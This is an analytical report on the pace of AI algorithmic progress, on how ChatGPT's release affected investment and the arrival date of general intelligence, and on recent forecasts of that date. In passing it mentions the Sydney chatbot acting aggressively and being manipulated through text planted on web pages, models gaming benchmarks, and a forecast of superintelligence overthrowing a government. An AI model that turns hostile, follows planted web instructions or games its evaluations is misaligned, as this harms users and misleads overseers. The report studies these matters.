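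Discoveries are also becoming more expensive. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times as many as GPT-3's pre-training. Fewer groups could then afford to make the same discovery independently, so a group that made it might bring it forward by more time than it would today.

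These figures are lower bounds because they leave out failed attempts, which can consume a lot of resources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The catalogue also leaves out secret methods and all of post-training. Barnett did not estimate how much each innovation improved a model, so one that took few resources to develop may have mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

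### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, which may be the largest omission from their account. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a summary of a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, attributes most of the progress not explained by compute to better data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text and text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

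Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the effects of better data and better recipes for building models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12.0-fold improvement over the six years, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold improvement. The newest recipe with the newest data improved on the oldest pair by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold improvement that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

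Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for large models. A large model can absorb much more poor text than a small one, and filtering too strictly leaves it with too little to train on. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much selection could improve them. The results depend on the choice of test too. A varied dataset called the Pile did worse than the simpler one from 2019, probably because its patents, legal opinions and computer code were little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

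In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, and by 2026 a small open project called nanochat could match its performance for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better engineering and 8 from better data. These are guesses by someone who has never trained a language model, but they show how costs can fall this far without any single major discovery.

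Improvements in training data are harder than compute to use in forecasting when general intelligence will arrive, because text chosen to raise scores on school-style questions may do little for the abilities that models still lack.

### Estimates for the whole of training

Some later estimates try to include post-training. Cunningham and colleagues compare several of them, including one of 3.5-fold a year by Whitfill and colleagues. Anson Ho's best guess in the review for Epoch AI is tenfold, though he admits it could change from day to day. Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold covers whatever Anthropic counts as an improvement in efficiency.

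| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 | About 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training | 3.5 |
| Amodei | Improvements at a leading company | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | All training | About 10 (2 to 50) |

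Part of the spread is real, because the estimates cover different stages of training and different sizes of model. The rest comes from poor data. To measure the trend, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and score on a test that stays useful for years, but companies often keep the compute secret, and models soon reach the top of most tests. Ho found published estimates for pre-training alone that ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One common method is to choose a level of performance and fit a line through the few models that reached it with progressively less compute. With so few points, this has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

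Comparing individual models can be more informative. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates from this and similar models that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on how gains are counted. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that buys more chips. Communication between the chips slows training from 60% of their theoretical speed to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips' full power as growth in compute, it counts the same improvement twice. The post suggests that Amodei's figure includes gains of this kind.

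This uncertainty affects the result of the displacement formula less than one might expect. If physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a technique with a gain of 5 brings the date forward by about nine months when algorithms improve twofold a year, and by nearly four months when they improve fiftyfold.

### The faster rise since 2024

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score rose faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning models trained with RLVR appeared in the same year and may have caused the change, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

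The timing only loosely supports this explanation. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the estimated change of pace. Only a few models a year set a new record, so the estimated date is probably imprecise, and the gap doesn't rule the explanation out. But the two events coincide less closely than a graph might suggest.

A single new method would also normally raise capability once, after which progress would continue at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which the ECI rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, at a much higher cost per answer. That would be a one-time gain of about 15 points. Reasoning models could explain a lasting change of pace only if developers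 kept adding to this gain, for example by spending more on reinforcement learning each year. They did this at first, but according to Toby Ord's analysis, such increases soon become very expensive.

Other causes could also explain the timing. In his review, Ho describes companies spending billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and warns that developers may train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work. He also notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so larger pre-training runs are an unlikely explanation. Better data and better post-training remain about equally plausible.

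The best evidence that RLVR contributed to the faster rise comes from the controlled comparisons, where it greatly improved accuracy on mathematics and code. The case would be stronger if models without reasoning training had kept improving at the old pace, or if the index had sped up mainly on tasks that a program can check. The fact that the faster rise coincided with the arrival of RLVR adds only a little to this evidence, and it can't show how much of the rise is due to RLVR.

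### Which advances moved the trend

The transformer stands out from the other innovations because its advantage grew as compute budgets grew. Without it, each further increase in compute would have produced less improvement, and progress would have fallen further behind the trend every year. Losing any one of the methods whose gain stays constant would have left progress only slightly behind.

By this standard, a new technique's gain at one model size is a poor guide to its importance. Researchers need to measure the gain at several sizes and see whether it grows, which they have rarely done for post-training. Gundlach and colleagues leave open whether the gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale, and the comparisons of RLVR on small models cannot show whether they do.

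A study that credits an improvement to compute will understate the importance of the algorithmic advances that made the compute usable. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of research on model design was to make very large training runs possible. Without methods that keep training stable and spread the work over thousands of chips, a company could not have used the extra hardware it bought.

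Instruction tuning and RLHF are missing from the estimates for a different reason. The studies of pre-training measure how well a model predicts text, while these techniques aim to change how it responds to people. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists RLHF and RLVR among the changes that cannot really be expressed as efficiency. The absence of instruction tuning and RLHF is therefore not evidence that they had little effect on when general intelligence will arrive. Any spending on chips that they encouraged would appear in these studies as growth in compute.

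## What the release of ChatGPT did to investment and to the date

A study that measures growth in compute cannot show how much of that growth a popular product caused. ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a technique that may have brought general intelligence closer by attracting investment. Several people involved have described how they made it, and two well-informed observers have debated its effect using numerical estimates.

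### From the first experiments to the product

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought the idea impractical, because human judgements are expensive. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered a first experiment in which a program would supply the feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people, and the experiment worked surprisingly well.

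Getting RLHF to work on language models took longer. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he hoped to have a version working in the first half of 2018, a schedule he says was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018 that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then led a follow-up that made the method look ready for products, and Ryan Lowe led the work of applying it, which produced InstructGPT.

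John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it grew out of a separate project, WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser. People who ask questions usually want to ask follow-up questions, so his team made the next version a conversational assistant. They built it on GPT-3.5, a newer base model that finished training at the beginning of 2022. GPT-4 finished training that August, and its first tuned versions were so impressive that people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while. The team later combined its chat data with the data for following instructions.

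OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a "low-key research preview". Willison (2023) quotes a press account in which employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users by January.

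### The estimates of Christiano and Habryka

In January 2023 Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' earnings. Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

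Christiano found the figure unreasonable at first. Many other things had also influenced investment, including GPT-3, the transformer, and decisions by the leaders of Google and Microsoft. If each received credit on this scale, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. Habryka replied with a calculation:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google.
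2. That total could vary by about 50% depending on markets and products, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of the variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well products did.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion was therefore 8% to 20% of the part that depended on products, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product in years.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined investment, he said he could probably accept the $10 billion figure. He also corrected his own objection, since the variances of independent causes add up but their standard deviations do not. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have a standard deviation of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

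The two still disagreed about the date. An extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of Habryka's total. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He didn't show how he reached this, but the displacement formula gives a similar answer. Raising effective compute by 2% to 5% brings the date forward by about 3 to 7 days if compute otherwise grows fifteenfold a year, and by about 7 to 16 days if it grows threefold.

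Habryka expected the new money to have more effect per dollar than average, because much of it would go directly towards general intelligence. He guessed a multiplier of three to five, which raises Christiano's estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and he expected the extra investment to attract further investment. His final estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

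| Change to the actual history | Estimated delay | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano does not work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| Investment is 2–5% lower in one year only | Less than 1 week | Christiano |
| Investment is 2–5% lower from then on | 1–2 weeks | Christiano |
| OpenAI does not release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| ChatGPT does not bring in the extra money or intensify the race | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |

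The first estimate is small partly because it measures the effect of removing only one researcher. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Habryka's range of 8 to 16 weeks requires a much larger increase in effective compute than $10 billion of typical spending would produce. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a shift of that length means multiplying it by about 1.5 to 2.3. Even a 5% increase in investment that had five times the usual effect would multiply it by only 1.25. Most of his estimate therefore depends on the race and on later investment, which are the hardest parts to check.

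The total in the first step is also doubtful. One commenter calculated that a large technology company putting $50 billion into AI in 2023 would have to hire about 55,000 people, when its whole staff was perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion was more likely the total for all the major companies. In that case ChatGPT matters more, because $10 billion would be a fifth of what those companies were investing. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a 20% rise shifts the date by about three and a half weeks.

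### Whether example dialogues would have been enough

ChatGPT may have brought the date forward by months, but RLHF contributed little to that if a simpler method would have produced an equally successful product. Christiano thought that supervised training, in which a model imitates good dialogues, would have had a very similar effect. Habryka thought this was probably the crux of their disagreement. He expected good dialogues to be much harder to produce, and the resulting model to be harder to control, especially when users tried to make it say something offensive. Christiano answered that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

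Two OpenAI models came close to a direct test. According to commenters, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shared a GPT-3.5 base model. OpenAI trained the first to imitate answers that people had written or rated highly, and the second with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. A commenter who used the models most days noticed a big improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one after that. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, where the model tries to pass as human, but on the day ChatGPT came out thought it was clearly better at dialogue.

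These are personal impressions, and the models may have differed in more than the last stage of training. OpenAI warned that it might train different models on different data even when it used the same method. ChatGPT also seemed able to take in more of a conversation at once, which would make it more coherent regardless of RLHF. Text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so a small gap between the two models suggests that reinforcement learning added little beyond those ratings. The ratings themselves may still have mattered, since OpenAI's raters had clearly preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on demonstrations.

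Habryka found stronger support in Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney could be aggressive towards users, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that supervised training had produced a product with no commercial future, while the RLHF version was a success.

Others in the discussion blamed Microsoft's execution. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot did not, even though neither had been trained with the kind of RLHF used for ChatGPT. Sydney also read web pages, and some users planted text online to manipulate it. Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF because there are so many differences between it and the other models, and its training method is a guess.

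The case showed that the earlier comparison had left out how often models produce something disastrous when users provoke them. Two models can differ greatly in this even if they answer ordinary questions equally well. One commenter suggested that RLHF helps more with avoiding bad answers than with producing good ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the bad answers, so RLHF could have mattered commercially even if it hardly changed the average answer.

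Much of ChatGPT's appeal had little to do with either training method. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try, while earlier models were aimed at software developers. Most people had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. Another commenter gave most of the credit to the free, convenient chat window. This seems to be supported by text-davinci-002, which had been available through the API for months without causing a similar reaction.

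Schulman's later account supports parts of both positions. He told Patel that someone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have made something fairly close to ChatGPT, but not with a single round of training on human-written text, because even excellent text is hard for a model to imitate perfectly. The developer would have needed several rounds of having people edit the model's answers and then training it on the edited versions. He described this as looking "a bit more like RL" (reinforcement learning). He also thought that adding a chat window to another OpenAI model, which was trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT, would have come fairly close.

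So Christiano was probably right that OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning, and Habryka was right that a good collection of dialogues would not have been enough. The chat format also helped with training. Schulman found that data labellers had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave than of what it meant to complete a text helpfully. A developer could have used this with or without RLHF.

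### What later investment can show

The race that Habryka described did happen. *Google's Cloud CEO hits back at A.I. competitors* (Prakash, 2023) credits the launch of ChatGPT with starting an arms race among the big technology companies. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* mentions reports that Google's management declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, moved teams to AI. Microsoft agreed a $10 billion deal with OpenAI. That sum matches Habryka's estimate, but his estimate was for the increase across the whole industry, and Microsoft might have invested some of the money without ChatGPT. Christiano noted in early 2023 that language-model start-ups were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations and that applications were earning hundreds of millions of dollars.

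A one-off $10 billion looks small compared with the growth since then. Epoch AI's growth rates for OpenAI's data centres, which include the company's forecast, imply a 56-fold increase in capacity from 2023 to 2027. At that pace, the date depends more on when the expansion began than on the amount invested in 2023.

Suppose that without ChatGPT the same expansion had started *d* months later. If physical compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, and algorithms stay on schedule, general intelligence arrives later by

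*t* = *d* × ln *c* / (ln *c* + ln *a*)

When *c* and *a* are both 3, *t* is half of *d*. A three-month delay to the expansion then moves the date by about six and a half weeks, and a one-year delay moves it by six months. The shift would be larger if ChatGPT also sped up work on algorithms by drawing more researchers into the field, and smaller if a late start led to faster spending afterwards.

There is some evidence about *d*. According to NDTV, Pichai said at a later conference that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but conceded that it still had many problems. Christiano expected the public to realise how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which came in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. A delay of three to four months would imply a shift of about six to nine weeks, which is more than Christiano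 estimated and overlaps the low end of Habryka's range.

But Pichai was speaking after ChatGPT's release, and he had a reason to make Google's delay sound short. Fortune (2023) reports a more cautious remark that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, made four weeks before the release. Asked whether Google would let people generate text and images in bulk without controls, he said it would not yet, because that would be irresponsible. OpenAI might also have sold GPT-4 mainly to developers, as it had its earlier models, if ChatGPT had not shown how many people wanted to use a chatbot.

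A rival chatbot might not have set off the same expansion either. OpenAI's own employees underestimated ChatGPT's first-week popularity at least tenfold, so nobody can say confidently how the public would have received a more cautious product from Google. If the expansion had come a year later, after a comparable success, the formula gives a shift well above even Habryka's estimate. If investors would have moved within weeks of seeing GPT-4 anyway, the shift is small. The later growth in data centres fits both possibilities equally well, because it shows how large the expansion became but not what would have started it without ChatGPT.

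Even without new investors, a popular product can improve the next round of training by providing more data. Schulman says GPT-4 improved after its launch partly because of repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting new data. The release of ChatGPT could also affect regulation. Habryka feared that a race between Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder, while a commenter suggested that public alarm, together with large companies' interest in rules that burden smaller rivals, could lead to regulation that slows the whole field.

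RLHF's share of the effect depends on how long OpenAI would have taken to build ChatGPT by another method. If Schulman's alternative of repeated editing and retraining would have delayed a similar product and the expansion by two months, then by the same calculation RLHF brought the date forward by about one month. If OpenAI could have finished an equally good product by November 2022 without RLHF, then RLHF had almost no effect on the date through this release, however much money ChatGPT attracted.

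## How forecasters count these advances

Christiano and Habryka estimated, in weeks, the effect of one product. Published forecasts of general intelligence almost never give such an estimate for a single technique. A new training method affects these forecasts indirectly, by changing a trend, bringing a named milestone closer, or altering a forecaster's general judgement.

### METR's time horizons

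METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *P* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5.

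A horizon of 16 hours would have to double seven times to reach a working year, about 2,000 hours. METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and at that rate seven doublings would take 1.7 years. Over the whole series since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days, and at that rate they would take 3.7 years.

Neither calculation includes a specific technique, but the fast period includes the arrival of RLVR. Anyone who extrapolates from 2024 therefore assumes that developers will keep finding improvements at that pace, so a technique that only keeps models on the trend should not change the forecast. A technique that doubles the horizon beyond the trend brings the forecast forward by one doubling time, or three to six months.

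It has become harder to tell whether a technique does this. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit.

### Forecasts of an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, a narrower milestone than general intelligence. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

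Claude Opus 4.6 influenced Kokotajlo's revision in three ways. Its result extended the time-horizon trend. Based on that result and others, he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The model also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend, lowering this requirement alone brings the forecast forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

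By August the group had come to trust time horizons less, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite value would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Suppose that uplift is now *u*, that an Automated Coder would raise it to *U*, and that uplift minus one doubles every *D* months. The wait in months is then

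*t* = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and 5 months for *D*. The answer depends heavily on *u*, which is hard to measure.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
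| 4 | A survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate it | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

In this calculation, a technique counts only if it makes engineers work faster. Raising uplift from 2 to 3 would save five months, while a technique that only made models write better essays would save no time.

The group's other new method uses revenue. A leading company's annual revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it builds an Automated Coder. With this method, a model trained for accountancy could sell well and make the forecast earlier without being any better at programming. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that revenue depends on much besides capability, and they give uplift the most weight.

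Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He guessed the inputs to each before seeing the results, but he made all the guesses himself, and the group admits it may have favoured its existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. These forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a deliberate pause would not show that they were wrong.

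### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

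Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs. All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

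The forecasters tried several methods. Extrapolating the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028. Extrapolating research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, and a later date when they also require those histories to match a slower pace in May. They say the modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They are less sure why their earlier model was wrong, and call their analysis of that question highly preliminary.

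How far forecasters should move a milestone's date depends on whether progress jumped once or became permanently faster. If the milestone is *G* points away on an index that rises by *r* points a year, the wait is *G* / *r* years. For example, if *G* is 30 and *r* is 15, the wait is two years. A technique that adds 5 points once shortens it by four months. A lasting 1.9-fold increase in *r* shortens it by more than eleven months, and by proportionately more if the milestone is further away.

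Public models' scores don't show which of these happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could read them as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that reading. This may also be why Epoch AI's index of public models had looked so steady.

Other forecasters revised their dates in the same two weeks, but they were largely responding to the same report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks the companies' own statements should have persuaded them months earlier.

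### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defines general intelligence as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, at some time before 2100, that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert's date for it is 2050. For superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, the date is 2047.

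The 2050 median applies only if general intelligence arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by one half gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. The answers do not show how a panellist weighed RLVR or any other technique. In another report from 2026, the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

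Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the predictions of anyone who takes part. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which also has to assemble a complicated model car.

The table lists these forecasts alongside others from November, including two from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Paul Christiano gave his in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), and the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave his in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

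| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in all mainly non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | Median of August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | Median of October 2032 |
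| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Below 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil, November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
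| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from forecasters predicting different milestones. Erdil, for example, expects much stronger models soon but full automation much later. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### Why the Metaculus median moved later

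Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" became 16 months later, moving from April 2027 to August 2028. Meanwhile the ECI kept rising, at a rate that Lifland and colleagues put at 15 points a year in August 2026. It seems strange that forecasters expected the milestone later when models were improving so steadily.

The question's criteria explain part of this. A single system has to meet four conditions:

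- It passes a text-based Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize.
- It answers at least 90% of a difficult set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

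The ECI combines many scores, so a large gain in mathematics or programming raises it. The Metaculus question requires every condition to be met, so the same gain doesn't bring the date closer if the obstacle is an Atari game. Some obstacles have little to do with ability, because the Loebner competition no longer runs and a model trained on most of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers. Somebody would also have to build or adapt a system for this test and announce the result, and AI companies have little reason to do so.

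But the criteria did not change during those eleven months, so they cannot by themselves explain the change in the median. The simplest additional cause is the passage of time. If forecasters think the event is equally likely to happen in any month, given that it has not happened yet, their median always stays the same distance ahead. It was 20 months ahead in August 2025, so eleven months without the event would have moved it to March 2028. The actual median was five months later than that.

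On this assumption, waiting accounts for about two-thirds of the change. The other five months could reflect new participants, a growing suspicion that nobody would run the test, or doubt about progress, and we can't tell which from the median alone. Treating all 16 months as evidence that general intelligence had become more distant would be a mistake. The July figure also predates GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which are more relevant to the Atari condition than most benchmark results are.

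### The argument from expensive training

Patel and Beren Millidge gave a different reason for later dates, which is that developers buy expert-written material for each new skill. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that companies are wasting money by training models in advance to use Excel or a web browser if models will soon learn on the job as people do. Because companies were spending the money, he inferred that they expected models to remain poor at learning from experience. In that case, he argued, general intelligence is not close.

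Patel illustrated the cost with a dinner conversation. A biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this from training. Patel agreed about the single task but thought the difficulty was that every job contains many such tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved.

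One objection is that teaching a model a common skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for widely used tools, which weakens his dilemma considerably. A company would train its models to use Excel in advance even if they could learn it on the job, so its spending on that training is weak evidence of whether they can. Better evidence would be the cost of teaching a model one more skill, and whether that cost is falling.

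Others replied that models need only become good at AI research, after which automated researchers could find a better way to learn. Patel thought it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. A reader replied that the systems would only have to speed up the usual research process. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, AI that does nearly all the programming and helps to analyse experiments might shorten the last 5 to 15 of those years to 1 to 3.

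The same reader suggested that a large group of AI agents could learn quickly even if each one learned slowly. The agents could notice a missing skill, build training tasks for it and update the model. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it at once. The reader conceded that this would not work for a skill such as winning a war, which nobody can practise in 1,000 places at the same time.

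Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). His opinion of current models changed less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still describes them as worse than people at almost everything and says that GPT-6 cannot do his video editing.

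He now treats AI research as a skill that models can learn through narrow training. Researchers can check their progress against measures such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. Methods developed for one purpose also often work for others. The transformer's inventors tested it on translation, and it later worked for images. Expensive training in AI research could therefore improve models in all other fields.

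Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers there, objects that most of the work is in defining a measure that models cannot game and building the data to go with it. Patel replies that better data has mostly come from filtering text and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers do without expertise in any other field. His evidence is his study with J. Han, which covered only pre-training. It doesn't address Millidge's point, which was about doctors and other specialists who write material for particular skills. Paying for such material is still some evidence that models will not learn medicine or accountancy by themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do AI research.

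### Whether an ingredient is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that an intelligent system has to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, then use that knowledge to predict the results of its actions and plan. On this view, better post-training makes a language model stronger without bringing general intelligence much closer. Other researchers point to different missing abilities, such as learning from very few examples or continuing to learn after training ends.

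People who think present methods may be enough reply that a model could acquire some of these abilities without a new kind of network. The reader who answered Patel suggests that reinforcement learning on varied enough tasks might produce an agent that can take notes in an unfamiliar situation and work out what to do. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which is consistent with this. But a benchmark game is far shorter than a job, and notes may not adequately replace lasting changes to a model's knowledge.

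A forecaster who is unsure can combine both possibilities:

*P* = (1 − *q*) × *A* + *q* × *B*

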